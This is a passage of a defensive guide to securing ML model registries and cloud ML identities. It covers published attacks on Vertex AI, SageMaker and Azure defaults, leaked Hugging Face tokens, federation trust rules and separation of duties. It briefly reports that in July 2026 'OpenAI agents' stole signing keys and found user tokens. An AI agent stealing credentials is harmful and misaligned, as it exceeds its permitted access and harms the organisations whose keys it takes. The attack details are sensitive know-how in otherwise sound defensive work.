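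A running job has the platform identity's permissions instead of those of the person who started it, as Google Cloud states in its documentation. A user who is allowed to start jobs but not to read a certain bucket can therefore write a job that reads it for them. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which a less privileged user tricks a program into using its greater authority.

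Someone who can run code on a cloud machine can usually get the identity's token easily. Cloud machines have a metadata service, a local address where programs can request a token for the machine's identity. Legitimate programs depend on this service, and it gives tokens to an intruder's program in the same way.

### Vertex AI

Vertex AI has several default identities, and researchers have taken over three of them. Unit 42 published the first two cases in November 2024, according to The Hacker News (2024).

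In the first case, the researchers needed only permission to create custom training jobs. They submitted a container image with a back door, and it ran as the Custom Code Service Agent. This identity could read, write, create and delete every storage bucket in the project, and read all the tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. It could also list all the project's service accounts, which would help an attacker start mapping the graph of identities and access.

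In the second case, the researchers deployed a model that they had altered to give them control of the machine serving it. An employee who imports a poisoned model from a public site could deploy one by accident. The serving account had read-only permissions, so the researchers' attempts to create, change or delete anything failed. But the account could read every deployed model in the project, including other teams' models, and the researchers could download all of them. In the eight-team example, if all the teams deployed from one project, deploying one poisoned model would have exposed all 40 models to copying, although no team had given another any access.

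Google told Unit 42 that it had fixed both problems. In its current Google Cloud documentation, Google guarantees the serving account access only to the model files that the platform makes available to it, and tells customers not to rely on any other permission. But the Custom Code Service Agent still seems to have had broad access more than a year later.

In research published on 15 January 2026, Shparaga and Hasson examined Ray, a library that spreads a computation over many machines and that Vertex AI can run for its customers. They found that a user with the Viewer role, which is supposed to allow only reading, could open a Ray cluster's page in Google's console and click a link to get a command line with root privileges on the main machine. From there, the researchers took the Custom Code Service Agent's token from the metadata service and could read and write storage buckets and BigQuery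 data. A person listed in the inventory as a reader could therefore replace a model file. Google replied that the service was "working as intended", though it passed the report to its product team.

The other finding in *Double Agent* is an attack on the Agent Engine, the part of Vertex AI that runs customers' AI agents. Developers supply an agent's tools as ordinary Python code. The researchers had permission to update an existing agent, so they hid a back door in a currency conversion tool and sent the agent a request that used the tool. The back door then ran as the Reasoning Engine Service Agent, which could read the project's storage buckets and the agents' conversations and stored memories. The researchers needed no storage permission of their own because Vertex AI accepted the new code from a public bucket in any account.

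Unit 42 reached the same identity by deploying a new agent. *Double Agents* reports that the stolen credentials could read every storage bucket in the customer's project and access private repositories where Google kept the platform's container images. The token's scope included Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but the identity had no permissions in those services by default, so the researchers could not read anyone's mail. OECD's *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions* (2026) lists the finding under 31 March 2026. Two groups found much the same permissions within three months, so a mistake by either is unlikely.

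Google responded by rewriting its documentation and changing how its development kit deploys agents, so Unit 42's original code may no longer work. It also advised customers to replace the default identity with one of their own. The wide read access most likely remains, because Unit 42 does not report that Google narrowed the default permissions, and Google's current documentation still warns that service agents may have read-only access to all storage and BigQuery data in a project. Given what Shparaga and Hasson could write in January, the access may not be limited to reading, so administrators should check the actual permissions in their own projects.

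She should also look at the main Agent Platform Service Agent, which none of these researchers took over. Google Cloud currently lists permissions for it that include uploading, updating, exporting and deleting models, and obtaining access tokens for service accounts. It needs these permissions to do its work, but it belongs near the centre of a graph of who can alter a model.

### SageMaker

Amazon SageMaker divides its users and notebooks into domains so teams can work separately. If a customer creates a domain with Quick Setup, SageMaker also creates a role for it and attaches the broad AmazonSageMakerFullAccess policy. Palo Alto Networks showed on 9 October 2024 that this policy let a user cross from one domain to another.

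The attack used only permissions granted by the policy, which blocked administrative actions on domains and user profiles but not on notebooks. An attacker with a notebook in one domain could list all the roles in the company's Amazon account and pick another domain's role. The attacker could then create a new notebook that ran under that role, generate a link to open it, and use any data and models the role could access.

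Suppose that each team in the eight-team example had its own domain, and that each domain's role could write only to that team's five models. A list of direct grants would correctly show five models for each role. But a user in any domain could still have reached all 40, because every role could start a notebook as any of the others.

The same step bypassed a restriction on stored credentials. SageMaker Canvas, a tool for building models without programming, stores the credentials for outside data sources as secrets, each with a policy that lets only its own domain's role read it. A user who had moved into that role could therefore read the secrets. The secrets could give access to services such as Snowflake or Salesforce, so the user could continue outside Amazon's cloud.

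Palo Alto Networks also found a way to take complete control of some accounts. An additional SageMaker policy for pipelines let users create small programs in Lambda, another Amazon service, and run them under any role that Lambda could assume. In accounts connected to Databricks, a data-processing company, the installation template had left behind such a role, with full rights over IAM. A notebook user could run a program under that role to create a new administrator. The attack required both the pipeline policy and the Databricks role, which different teams may well have approved. Identities that outside products leave behind during installation therefore belong in the inventory too.

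The post describes these problems as risks for customers to manage and reports no fix by Amazon. Hawkins, writing after January 2025, describes another attack that needed only AmazonSageMakerFullAccess. The attacker attaches a script to an existing notebook, restarts the notebook and gains root on the machine. So the policy was still very powerful some months after the first findings. Amazon can revise the policy for all customers at once, though, so it may allow different things in October 2026. An administrator can check whether the current version lets a user create notebooks and pass them any role that SageMaker can assume. If it does, the route between domains is probably still open.

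### Azure Machine Learning

Azure Machine Learning organises work into workspaces. A workspace normally reaches storage and other services through a managed identity, which is an account whose credentials Azure stores and renews. The machines that run training jobs and serve models can also have managed identities.

There is less evidence about these identities than about those on the other two platforms. Hawkins's attack on Azure used a data scientist's own permissions. The default identity is involved only when a machine loads the altered model and runs the code hidden in it. If that machine has a managed identity, the attacker can try to use its permissions as well. The roles the company has assigned to that identity determine how much the attacker gains, so Hawkins's attack does not show what the gain would be in any particular workspace.

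Two Azure workspaces that look separate in the console may share a storage account, and an identity that can write to the whole account can then alter the models of both. An administrator should therefore list the roles of each workspace's managed identity, paying particular attention to any that cover a whole storage account or resource group (Azure's rough equivalent of a project), and check which identity each training machine and endpoint uses.

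### Replacing a default identity

All three providers let customers create an identity to use instead. The customer gives it access only to the data and models one job needs and attaches it to that job.

| Default identity | What runs under it | Latest evidence about its access | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom Code Service Agent, Vertex AI | Custom training jobs and Ray clusters | Could read and write project storage in January 2026 | A custom service account, chosen when starting the job or creating the cluster |
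| Serving account, Vertex AI | Containers that answer requests to a custom-trained model | Could copy other teams' models in 2024; Google has fixed this | A custom service account, chosen when deploying the model |
| Reasoning Engine Service Agent, Vertex AI | AI agents on the Agent Engine | Could read all project storage in March 2026 | A service account of the customer's own for the agent |
| Quick Setup role, SageMaker | Notebooks and jobs in a domain | Could borrow other domains' roles in October 2024; check the current policy | A role that names its buckets and can pass on only listed roles |
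| Managed identity, Azure Machine Learning | The workspace and some of its machines | Depends on the roles assigned; check each workspace | A user-assigned managed identity with narrower roles |

On Vertex AI, attaching a custom account to one job changes only that job. If a colleague leaves the account field blank on another job, it runs as the default identity, with all that identity's permissions. Anyone allowed to create jobs therefore still has an arrow to the default identity in the graph, even if every current job uses a custom account. A Ray cluster offers firmer protection because, according to Google Cloud, a setting on the cluster enforces the use of custom accounts for all its workloads.

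Replacing a default identity with a custom account can also give another identity new access. Google's instructions for using a custom account to serve predictions require the customer to make the main service agent an administrator of that account, which lets the agent control it. This may be acceptable, since the customer already trusts the platform to run the model, but the inventory should record this access.

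A carelessly configured replacement can be worse than the default. Shparaga and Hasson could not issue tokens for other accounts because the default token's scope was too narrow. A custom service account can obtain a token with a much wider scope, and Google Cloud tells customers to use such an account when their training code needs more access than the default allows. The account's roles are then almost the only limit on what it can do. If an administrator copies the default identity's long list of permissions to the new account to make sure nothing breaks, she loses the protection of the narrow scope and gains little except a separate name in the logs.

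Some work runs under the default identity whatever account the customer has configured. When Vertex AI processes a large batch of predictions, for example, it reads storage and BigQuery as the service agent. Google also allows at most 20 custom accounts per project, region and service. The eight teams' 48 jobs would exceed that limit if they all ran as training jobs in one project and region, and teams might be tempted to let several jobs share an account. If each team has its own project, six accounts per project are enough, and the default identity can reach only that team's five models.

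The list also needs to be redone when a team starts using a new feature. Google creates the Custom Code Service Agent only after a project runs custom training code, so an earlier list would not include it.

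## Replacing shared tokens with short-lived, narrow ones

After listing the identities that can reach each model, the administrator can start replacing the tokens they share. She can give each job a new token at every run, valid for about an hour and only for the models that job publishes, which limits the damage if a token is stolen. The hard part is writing the rule that determines which job may have which token, because a careless rule restores the shared access.

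### How registry tokens leak

Many tokens leak because developers paste them into code and then publish it. *+1500 HuggingFace API Tokens were exposed* (Lanyado, 2023) describes how researchers at the security company Lasso searched for such tokens in November 2023, in public files on Hugging Face and the code-hosting site GitHub. GitHub displayed only the first 100 results of a search, so the researchers ran a separate search for each possible pair of letters at the start of a token. They then sent each token they found to a Hugging Face service that returns its owner and permissions.

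The researchers found 1,681 valid tokens, which gave access to the accounts of 723 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Google. Of these, 655 allowed writing, 77 of them to an organisation's repositories. (TechTarget's *Exposed Hugging Face API tokens jeopardized GenAI models* attributes the 655 to organisations, but Lanyado counts users' tokens.) To show what a thief could have done, they created an empty model repository in Meta's Llama account. They could also have copied more than ten thousand private models.

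Some of the tokens belonged to whole organisations instead of individual users. Hugging Face had already declared this kind obsolete, and its Python library refused to log in with one, but only the library made this check. After the researchers changed a few lines of the library's code, Hugging Face's servers accepted an organisation token and let them download a private Microsoft model. Hugging Face fixed the flaw after Lasso reported it, and many token owners revoked their tokens the same day.

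Truffle Security, whose software searches files for credentials, published a newer count after the July 2026 intrusion. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 787 live Hugging Face tokens in the site's public datasets. Of these, 237 had write access and 70 had administrator rights over an organisation. The total is lower than Lasso's, but Lasso searched code on two sites and Truffle Security searched only datasets on one, so the difference doesn't show that people have become more careful.

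Ayrey could trace most of the tokens. Owners had accidentally put 63 of them into their own datasets. About 700 had leaked elsewhere before somebody collected them along with text or code from the web. The OpenAI agents also found their 14 user tokens in a public dataset. Datasets are often built from other datasets, so a token can spread long after its owner has deleted the original file, and only revoking it makes all the copies useless.

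Owners often fail to do this. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) retested credentials of all kinds that the company had found in public code and confirmed as valid in 2022. Over 64% still worked in January 2026. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked credentials, so it gains from alarming figures, but whether a credential still works is easy to test and hard to exaggerate.

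Tokens also leak from the machines that use them. GitGuardian examined data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack in which malicious software packages collected credentials from every machine that installed them. Of the 6,943 affected machines, 59% were build machines, which run automated jobs for a whole team. Each live credential appeared in about eight places on the same machine. According to Aikido (2026), versions of Hugging Face's client software before 1.16.0 often saved tokens in files that any other user or program on the machine could read.

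### The conversion bot and the Spaces incident

A shared identity can be dangerous even if nobody leaks its token. In 2024 the security company HiddenLayer studied a Hugging Face service that converted models from a format that can contain code to Safetensors, a format that can't. Any user could ask the service to convert any public model. A bot called SFconvertbot then proposed the converted file to the model's owner under its own name.

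HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* explains that the conversion service had to load the original file to convert it, and loading could run code hidden in the file. That code had access to the token of an official Hugging Face bot, so a thief could have used the token to propose changes to any repository on the site in the bot's name. HiddenLayer stopped before taking the token.

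The bot could only propose changes, which an owner had to accept, but owners trusted it. It had made 42,657 contributions by then, and the owner of one Google model with 3.8 million downloads a month had accepted a change from the bot and from nobody else. For each conversion, the bot proposed one file to one repository, so a token for that repository alone would have been enough.

The second incident of 2024 led Hugging Face to change its tokens. Users often store credentials with Hugging Face because the Spaces they host on its site need them. Hugging Face's *Space secrets leak disclosure*, which BTW Media dates to 31 May 2024, reports unauthorised access to the Spaces platform and a suspicion that the intruder had seen some of these credentials. Hugging Face revoked the tokens among them and removed organisation tokens, which it said made actions easier to trace and audit. It also changed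 the default to fine-grained tokens, which an owner can limit to chosen repositories.

In the same notice, Hugging Face said it planned to abolish its "classic" read and write tokens "in the near future". More than two years later, its *User access tokens* still lists both. A classic write token can change every repository its owner can change, including those belonging to an organisation, so an organisation whose members use them still faces many of the risks of the old organisation tokens.

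Hugging Face has become better at dealing with leaked tokens. It now scans uploads to public repositories and emails the author if it finds a working credential. According to Ayrey, it automatically revokes Hugging Face tokens only if they belong to an Enterprise customer, and many other owners ignore the email. Anyone who finds a stranger's Hugging Face token can revoke it through a public service, without any rights over the account.

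### How a job gets a token without storing a secret

Until 2026, a company that wanted an automated job to publish a model on Hugging Face had to give the job a stored token. Hugging Face's *GitHub Actions* describes the usual method, in which a user creates a token with write permission and saves it as a secret in a GitHub repository. Hugging Face's *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* announced an alternative on 8 June 2026. (CI, or continuous integration, means running jobs automatically when code changes.) With this method, called workload identity federation, a job exchanges a signed statement about itself for a short-lived token.

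Suppose a job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running such jobs, has finished a model and needs to publish it. Hugging Face's *Trusted Publishers* sets out the exchange:

1. The job asks GitHub for a statement about itself. GitHub writes one that gives the issuer (GitHub), the audience (Hugging Face) and the subject (this job, with its repository, branch and workflow file), and signs it with a private key.
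2. The job sends the statement to Hugging Face, together with the name of the model it wants to publish.
3. Hugging Face checks the signature with GitHub's public key, checks that the audience is Hugging Face, and compares the details of the job with rules that the model's owner has set.
4. If everything matches, Hugging Face returns a token that can write to that one repository and expires after 60 minutes.

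The signature prevents a thief from forging a statement. A job may send genuine statements to several services, and without the audience check, any of those services could pass one on to Hugging Face and receive a token as if it were the job.

Making the token short-lived would achieve much less if the job had to store a permanent secret to obtain it. According to Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization*, the company's storage system for large files uses time-limited tokens, but a program requests them with its ordinary Hugging Face token. A thief who has the ordinary token can keep requesting new time-limited ones. In federation, the job has no permanent secret in its code or settings for a thief to find.

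The log also improves, because Hugging Face records each upload under a special system user, with a reference to the issuer and the subject. An investigator can trace the upload to a repository and then, through GitHub's own log, to the person or event that started the job.

### Writing the trust rule

The owner's rule decides which jobs may receive a token. Hugging Face gives this example for a model called acme/awesome-model:

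| Line of the rule | What it keeps out |
|---|---|
| Provider: GitHub Actions | Statements signed by any other issuer |
| `repository = acme/awesome-model-training` | Jobs from every other repository on GitHub |
| `branch = main` | Jobs run from other branches, where nobody may have reviewed the code |
| `workflow = publish.yml` | Other jobs in the same repository, such as tests |

The repository line alone ties the rule to one codebase, but Hugging Face recommends adding the branch and the workflow. Without them, anyone who can add a branch to the training repository can write a new job there that publishes a model, even if the owner meant to allow only one publishing job.

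Hugging Face compares each line exactly. Some clouds allow wildcards, which save typing and cause most of the trouble. On Amazon's cloud, for instance, an administrator can compare the subject with a pattern in which an asterisk stands for any text. Suppose the company is called acme on GitHub and the fraud team keeps its training code in a repository called fraud-training. In GitHub's usual format for subjects, the administrator might write any of these patterns:

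| Pattern for the subject | Jobs it admits |
|---|---|
| `repo:acme/fraud-training:ref:refs/heads/main` | Jobs on the main branch of the fraud team's repository |
| `repo:acme/fraud-training:*` | Any job in that repository, on any branch |
| `repo:acme/*` | Any job in any of the company's repositories |
| `repo:acme*` | The same, plus any job of another GitHub organisation whose name begins with "acme" |

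A stranger can register a name such as acme-tools, so the last pattern opens the model to the public. The missing slash is easy to overlook, and nobody has a reason to check for it because all the company's own jobs work normally.

The third pattern is a more ordinary mistake. If all eight teams used that pattern for their publishing roles, each of the 48 jobs could get a token for any of the 40 models, bringing the number of job-model write permissions back to 1,920. The tokens would expire after an hour, but any job could ask for another.

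The administrator also needs to control who can change the rule. On Hugging Face, anyone with the Write role on a repository can manage its trusted publishers. An intruder who gets into one of their accounts for a few minutes could add a rule that names his own GitHub repository. He could then keep publishing to the model after the account's owner has changed her password and revoked her tokens. Hugging Face logs when a publisher is added or removed, so an alert on that event is worthwhile.

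### Stored keys, fine-grained tokens, federation and SPIFFE

Federation with an outside build service doesn't help a program that runs on the company's own machines, because GitHub has no record of it. SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for giving identities to such programs. A service on each machine checks a running program's attributes, such as which container image it came from, and issues it an identity like `spiffe://acme/fraud/publisher`. The identity comes as a certificate or a signed token, which the service automatically replaces before it expires.

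Unlike a bearer token, the certificate works only if the program using it proves that it holds the matching private key, so a thief who copies the certificate from a log or a network connection cannot use it. SPIFFE's signed tokens lack this protection, but they are easier to exchange for a registry's own token.

| Method | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored key or classic token | Works with almost any tool, on any machine | Works equally well for a thief, until someone revokes it |
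| Fine-grained registry token | Quick to create; a leak exposes only the chosen models | Someone still has to store it, replace it and remember where the copies are |
| Federation with a cloud or registry | Leaves no permanent secret in the job; each run gets a new token; the log identifies the job | Needs an issuer that the registry accepts, and an exact rule |
| SPIFFE identity | Covers the company's own machines and several clouds under one naming scheme | The company has to run the issuing service and guard its signing key |

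SPIFFE identifies the program making a request, and the registry's access rules determine what that program may do. Giving every job a SPIFFE identity but the same role mainly improves the log, because every job still has the same access.

Federation is the obvious choice for a company whose publishing jobs already run on a service such as GitHub Actions, since it takes an afternoon to set up and removes the need to store a long-lived secret. SPIFFE takes much more work and makes sense mainly for an organisation with many machines of its own. Fine-grained tokens remain useful for tools that support neither.

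### What Hugging Face supports

Hugging Face now offers seven ways to give a program access, and their reach varies enormously.

| Credential | What it can reach | How long it works |
|---|---|---|
| Classic read token | Every repository its owner can read, private ones included | Until revoked |
| Classic write token | The same, and every repository its owner can alter | Until revoked |
| Fine-grained token | Chosen repositories or organisations, with chosen permissions | Until revoked |
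| Service account token | As for a fine-grained token, but the organisation owns the account | Until revoked |
| Federated token for a repository | Writing to one repository | 60 minutes |
| Federated token for a user | Reading gated models the user has permission to use | 60 minutes |
| Organisation token exchange | The organisation's resources, with one member's rights | 8 hours by default, 30 days at most |

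(A gated model is a public one whose owner approves each person who wants to download it.)

Neither federated token suits a model server, which usually needs only to read one private model. The federated token for a user cannot read private repositories, and the one for a repository can write as well as read. A company that keeps its models private on Hugging Face therefore has to give its servers either the federated repository token or a stored fine-grained token that can only read. The stored token is probably better, because a thief could copy the model with either token but could replace it only with the one that can write.

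For stored tokens, an organisation can use a service account instead of an employee's account. Hugging Face's *Service Accounts for Enterprise organizations* (2026) announced these accounts on 12 June. A service account belongs to the organisation, so a job keeps working when the person who set it up leaves. Previously, a company had to run its jobs on an employee's tokens, and the log recorded the jobs' actions under that employee's name.

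Organisations on the Team and Enterprise plans can also control which of their members' tokens can access their resources. According to Hugging Face's *Tokens Management*, administrators can block classic tokens or, more strictly, require approval for every fine-grained token. Tokens that administrators create skip this approval, so a company that wants a second person to check the most powerful tokens will have to arrange that itself.

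Blocking classic tokens doesn't guarantee that the remaining ones are narrow. On 14 July, Hugging Face introduced ready-made sets of permissions, one of which is called Full Access (*Fine-Grained Token Presets*, 2026). A hurried user can choose it and get a token that counts as fine-grained but is presumably about as broad as a classic one. Administrators can see each fine-grained token's permissions in the organisation's token list, but unless the organisation requires approval, the token will already work by the time they notice it.

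Hugging Face's advice on sharing is also a little inconsistent. Its guide to user tokens recommends a separate token for each application, so that an owner can revoke one without affecting the others. But it also allows people to share a fine-grained token within their organisation, because a leak would do less harm. That is true, but the log would again not show which colleague or program had used the token.

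### MLflow and the cloud registries

MLflow is open-source software that many companies run themselves to record experiments and keep a model registry. Its access control is much simpler than Hugging Face's and is off by default. According to MLflow's *Authentication with Username and Password*, the server checks who is making a request only if an administrator starts it with a particular option. Even with that option on, MLflow let every user read everything by default and created an administrator account with a published default password, according to documentation from 2025.

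Once authentication is on, an administrator can give a user permission on a single registered model, at one of several levels from reading it to managing it. Version 3.13.0 added roles, which MLflow's *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC)* describes as named groups of permissions that can cover models, experiments and other resources. With roles, a company can set up the eight-team arrangement fairly directly, with one publishing role for each team's five models.

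MLflow's weak point is authentication. A job that logs in with a username and password has to store the password, which works until someone changes it. PyPI's *OIDC auth plugin for MLflow* describes a separate plugin that lets users log in through the company's central login system instead. The plugin can also assign permissions by pattern. A loose pattern gives a user access to too many models, so patterns need the same care as wildcards in a trust rule, which can give too many jobs access to one model.

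Some commercial versions of MLflow use the identities of the platform they run on. Red Hat's *About MLflow* explains that on OpenShift AI, MLflow checks every request against the caller's Kubernetes permissions. Each job can then use its own Kubernetes service account instead of an MLflow password. But anyone with Red Hat's standard edit role on a project automatically gets the corresponding rights in MLflow, so an engineer given that role to restart a program may also be able to alter the project's models.

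The large cloud providers' registries generally use the cloud's IAM instead of their own tokens. On Amazon's cloud, a GitHub job exchanges its signed statement for temporary credentials for a role. These credentials last one hour by default and twelve hours at most. The role's permissions determine which models the job can reach, so they have to limit access to the S3 storage as well as to SageMaker.

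Container registries have also been moving to short-lived tokens. A company that packages its model inside a container image needs to protect the image as carefully as the weights. Docker (2026) announced on 31 July that jobs on GitHub Actions can log in to Docker Hub, its public image store, with a new token for each run instead of a stored one. The feature is open to organisations with certain paid subscriptions and to the open-source projects that Docker sponsors.

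### Counting model-hours

A rough way to compare tokens is to multiply the number of models a token opens by the number of hours it would work after being stolen. The result, in model-hours, is the most access a thief could get by stealing the token as soon as it was issued. For the company with eight teams and 40 models, a one-year token for all the models gives 40 × 8,760 = 350,400 model-hours if nobody revokes it, while a one-hour token for one team's five models gives five.

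| Token | Models | Hours | Model-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared, valid for a year | 40 | 8,760 | 350,400 |
| One team's, valid for a year | 5 | 8,760 | 43,800 |
| Shared, valid for a year, but revoked a day after the theft | 40 | 24 | 960 |
| Shared, valid for an hour | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| One team's, valid for an hour | 5 | 1 | 5 |

Narrowing the token to one team divides the figure by eight, and shortening its life to an hour divides it by 8,760. Quick revocation also helps a lot, but it depends on somebody noticing the theft. For a token without an expiry date, the figure can be even higher than in the first row. Most of the credentials that GitGuardian retested had worked for at least three years. For a token covering 40 models, that would come to more than a million model-hours.

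The figure overstates the benefit of a short token lifetime in one respect, because a thief can copy a model in minutes. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each is 140 gigabytes. Downloading it at one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes, so a thief with an hour could copy three of the team's five models. He could replace a file even faster, and the altered file would remain after the token expired.

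If a thief uses a stolen token immediately, limiting how many models the token can reach matters more than limiting how many hours it lasts. A short lifetime mainly protects against people who find the token later in an old log, a backup or a public dataset, which the surveys of leaked tokens show is very common. An automated attacker that uses each credential within minutes of finding it is hindered less by a one-hour limit, and it also gains less from old leaks.

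### An intruder who is still inside the job

All these figures assume that the thief has the token but no longer has access to the job. An intruder who can still run code in the job can request a new statement and exchange it for a new token whenever the old one expires. Hugging Face tells owners of long jobs to renew their tokens this way, and it cannot distinguish the intruder's request from the job's. An intruder who stays for a week in a job that is allowed to publish five models has 5 × 168 = 840 model-hours, however short-lived each token is.

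An attacker can also steal the signed statement itself. PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, has used federation longer than Hugging Face and warns that an attacker who intercepts a statement can exchange it for tokens until the statement expires.

The most effective defence is to keep the publishing job short and do very little in it. A training run may last for weeks and use hundreds of outside packages, any of which might be malicious. If the training job only saves its result and a separate job uploads it, an intruder in the training job cannot request a token. GitHub Actions supports this separation because a job can request the identity statement needed to get a token only if its workflow file grants it that permission.

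In Hugging Face's own example, the publishing job starts by downloading and running an installation script from Hugging Face's website. Anyone who altered that script could request a token from inside the job. A cautious company would check a version of the client software and install it before the job runs.

PyPI points out that federation does not show whether anyone has modified a package before or after the build. If the training job saves an altered file, an uncompromised publishing job will still upload it with a valid token. The log will correctly record which job uploaded the file, which helps investigators but does not protect people who have already loaded the model.

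### Trusting the issuer

Federation makes the registry depend on the issuer. According to PyPI, whoever configures a trusted publisher trusts the identity provider, such as GitHub, and everyone authorised to use it. A thief who steals one company's stored token gets access only to that company's models, but one who stole GitHub's signing key could forge a statement for any job and obtain tokens for every model whose owner trusts GitHub.

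In July 2026 the OpenAI agents stole a signing key from Hugging Face and another from OpenAI's package store, so calling such thefts unlikely is not a good enough answer to the objection.

Most companies already trusted the issuer. When a company stores a token as a GitHub repository secret, GitHub holds that token, and an intruder who controlled GitHub could read it and use it for as long as it remained valid. Replacing the token with federation removes the permanent secret without adding another party to trust. However, a company that kept its token on its own machines would start to depend on GitHub, and it should weigh this against how well it has protected the token so far.

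Such a company can act as its own issuer, because Hugging Face accepts any issuer that follows the OpenID Connect standard, including a self-hosted GitLab server or the company's own login system. The company must then guard the signing key and be able to replace it quickly, which a small team may do less well than GitHub.

The people and programs authorised to use the issuer are a more everyday worry. Anyone who can change the publishing workflow on GitHub can publish a model, so each of those accounts belongs in the graph of who can reach the model. GitHub tokens also leak. In the same scan of public datasets, Ayrey found 349 live ones, of which 223 could write to repositories and 130 could change automated workflows. A thief whose stolen token could change the publishing workflow would not need a registry token, because GitHub would still confirm the edited workflow's identity to the registry.

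He could have done much the same when the workflow used a stored token, and he could also have kept a copy of the token. With federation, he loses access to the registry within an hour of losing access to GitHub, unless he has added a trust rule of his own. If the trust rule names the main branch, the company can make the first step harder by requiring a second person to approve any change to that branch.

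Hugging Face's token exchange for organisations is much riskier because it concentrates trust in one secret. It lets a company's own server obtain tokens for any member by giving the member's email address. The server authenticates with a stored client secret, and Hugging Face warns that anyone who has this secret can issue tokens for any member. The tokens expire after eight hours by default, but that offers little protection against a thief who has the secret and can issue more. A company that uses this feature has replaced many stored secrets with one that gives access to everything its members can reach, and it should guard that secret as it would an administrator's password.

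## Dividing who may train, approve, sign and deploy a model

A thief with a one-hour token for a single model can still do serious harm if the token permits every step of a release. If the steps are assigned to different identities, the thief has to compromise at least two of them to put an altered model into production. NHI Mgmt Group's *Should organisations treat model registries differently from other code platforms?* recommends separating the rights to upload, approve, sign and promote, because changing a model's metadata can be as dangerous as replacing its file.

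### One version from training to production

Suppose a company's fraud team trains version 12 of its fraud detector. Seven identities handle the model or its registry entry. The table uses hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes its hash. "Sign" means issuing the signature that model servers require before they load a model. The training row includes the short publishing job that uploads the result.

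| Identity | Read | Upload | Approve | Sign | Promote | Delete | Change permissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training job | The model it starts from | New versions of this model | No | No | No | No | No |
| Evaluation job | Versions awaiting approval | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Human approver | Test results and hashes | No | Versions they had no part in | No | No | No | No |
| Signing service | Approved versions | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
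| Deployment job | Approvals and signatures | No | No | No | Signed versions | No | No |
| Model server | The promoted version | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Registry administrator | Names and versions, not files | No | No | No | No | Retired versions | With a second administrator |

The training job uploads version 12 and a list of its files' hashes. It may add versions but not overwrite them, since an intruder in the job could otherwise change version 11, which is already in production. It also cannot delete anything, so the intruder cannot remove the version the team would roll back to. The job does not need permission to approve, sign or deploy models, and any of these permissions would help an intruder release an altered model.

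The evaluation job then loads version 12 and tests it. This job is the first identity to open the unapproved file, which may contain hidden code. The job should not have permission to approve models or upload files, because hidden code could use those permissions to approve its own model or swap the file after the test. The code might also falsify the results, so a separate process should load the model and a program outside that process should score its answers.

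The approver reviews the results, the code and data that produced the version, and the hashes. The approver doesn't need access to the weights, because nobody can check them by reading. The approval applies to the exact hashes, so it lapses if anyone changes a file. The approver can't sign or promote the version, because otherwise a thief with the approver's account could skip the later checks.

The signing service reads the approved files, recomputes their hashes and signs the list if the hashes match. It doesn't need the right to approve files, and if it had that right, it would be checking its own decisions. An intruder who takes over the service can sign an altered file, but still has to get that file into storage and promote it.

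The deployment job marks version 12 as the production version. It can choose any signed version, including an older one for a rollback, but cannot alter or remove signed versions. Each server then downloads version 12, checks the signature and loads the model. Servers answer requests from outside, so they are the most exposed identities in the table. An intruder on a server can copy the one model that server runs, but cannot change the copy that other servers load.

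The administrator assigns permissions and removes retired versions after a waiting period. Neither task requires reading a model or releasing one. The last column includes a second administrator because someone who can change permissions can use that right to gain all the others.

### Fixed and per-release separation

Under fixed separation, no identity can ever both upload and approve models. An administrator enforces this through permissions and checks it by looking for any identity that can do both. Fixed separation suits machines because a training job never has a good reason to approve anything.

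Colleagues who take turns training models need a more flexible rule. Under per-release separation, an engineer may hold the rights to both upload and approve models, but may not approve a version she uploaded. Permissions alone can't express this, so when somebody tries to approve a version, a program has to look up who uploaded it and refuse if it was the same person.

A program that only compares the uploader's name with the approver's can let an engineer approve her own work. If she starts a job that uploads the model, the registry records the job as the uploader, so the names differ and the check passes. The program therefore has to trace the upload back to the people who started the run or changed its code, and treat an AI agent's actions as those of the person it works for.

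### SageMaker's approval status

Amazon's SageMaker registry marks each model version as pending, approved or rejected. In projects built from SageMaker's ready-made templates, changing the status to approved starts deployment, according to *Update the Approval Status of a Model* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Anyone who can approve a version in these projects can therefore put it into production.

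Rejecting a version can also change which one is deployed, because the templates then deploy the latest version that is still approved. This allows a quick rollback, but a thief who can only reject versions could use it to bring back an outdated one. A team should therefore withdraw approval from old versions once it knows of a serious weakness in them.

Either a person or code can set the approval status. AWS suggests a pipeline step that approves a model version if it scores well enough. If the same role trains, tests and approves the model, splitting the pipeline into steps does not separate those permissions.

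AWS's *Set up Staging Construct Examples* describes finer control. An administrator defines stages such as Development, QA (quality assurance) and Production, then limits which roles can set each stage to a given status. In the example, a data scientist can approve a version for development and request QA approval, a QA specialist can approve it for QA and request production approval, and a lead engineer decides on production. IAM enforces this fixed separation by refusing any other request.

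The sample policies need changes before use. The text describes a QA stage but the code names it "Staging", so a QA specialist with the copied policy could not approve anything for QA. The policies also apply to all resources, so they cover every model in the company. They set no condition on the older approval status, which the same IAM action can change. The administrator should test whether a data scientist can include that status in an otherwise permitted request, because that status starts deployment in the templates.

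These conditions depend on the role and the requested status, not on who created the version, so SageMaker's stages can't enforce per-release separation. AWS can send a notification whenever the status changes, and a program could then compare the creator's identity with the approver's, but deployment may already have started. It is safer for the signing service to compare them before it signs the version.

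AWS's AmazonSageMakerModelRegistryFullAccess policy removes the separation by letting one role upload, approve and deploy a model. According to AWS's documentation, the policy lets a role create, update and delete model versions and set up servers for them, on all resources. AWS attaches it to an execution role when a customer enables registry permissions in the settings, so the administrator should check the platform's default identities for it.

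### Aliases and approval in Unity Catalog

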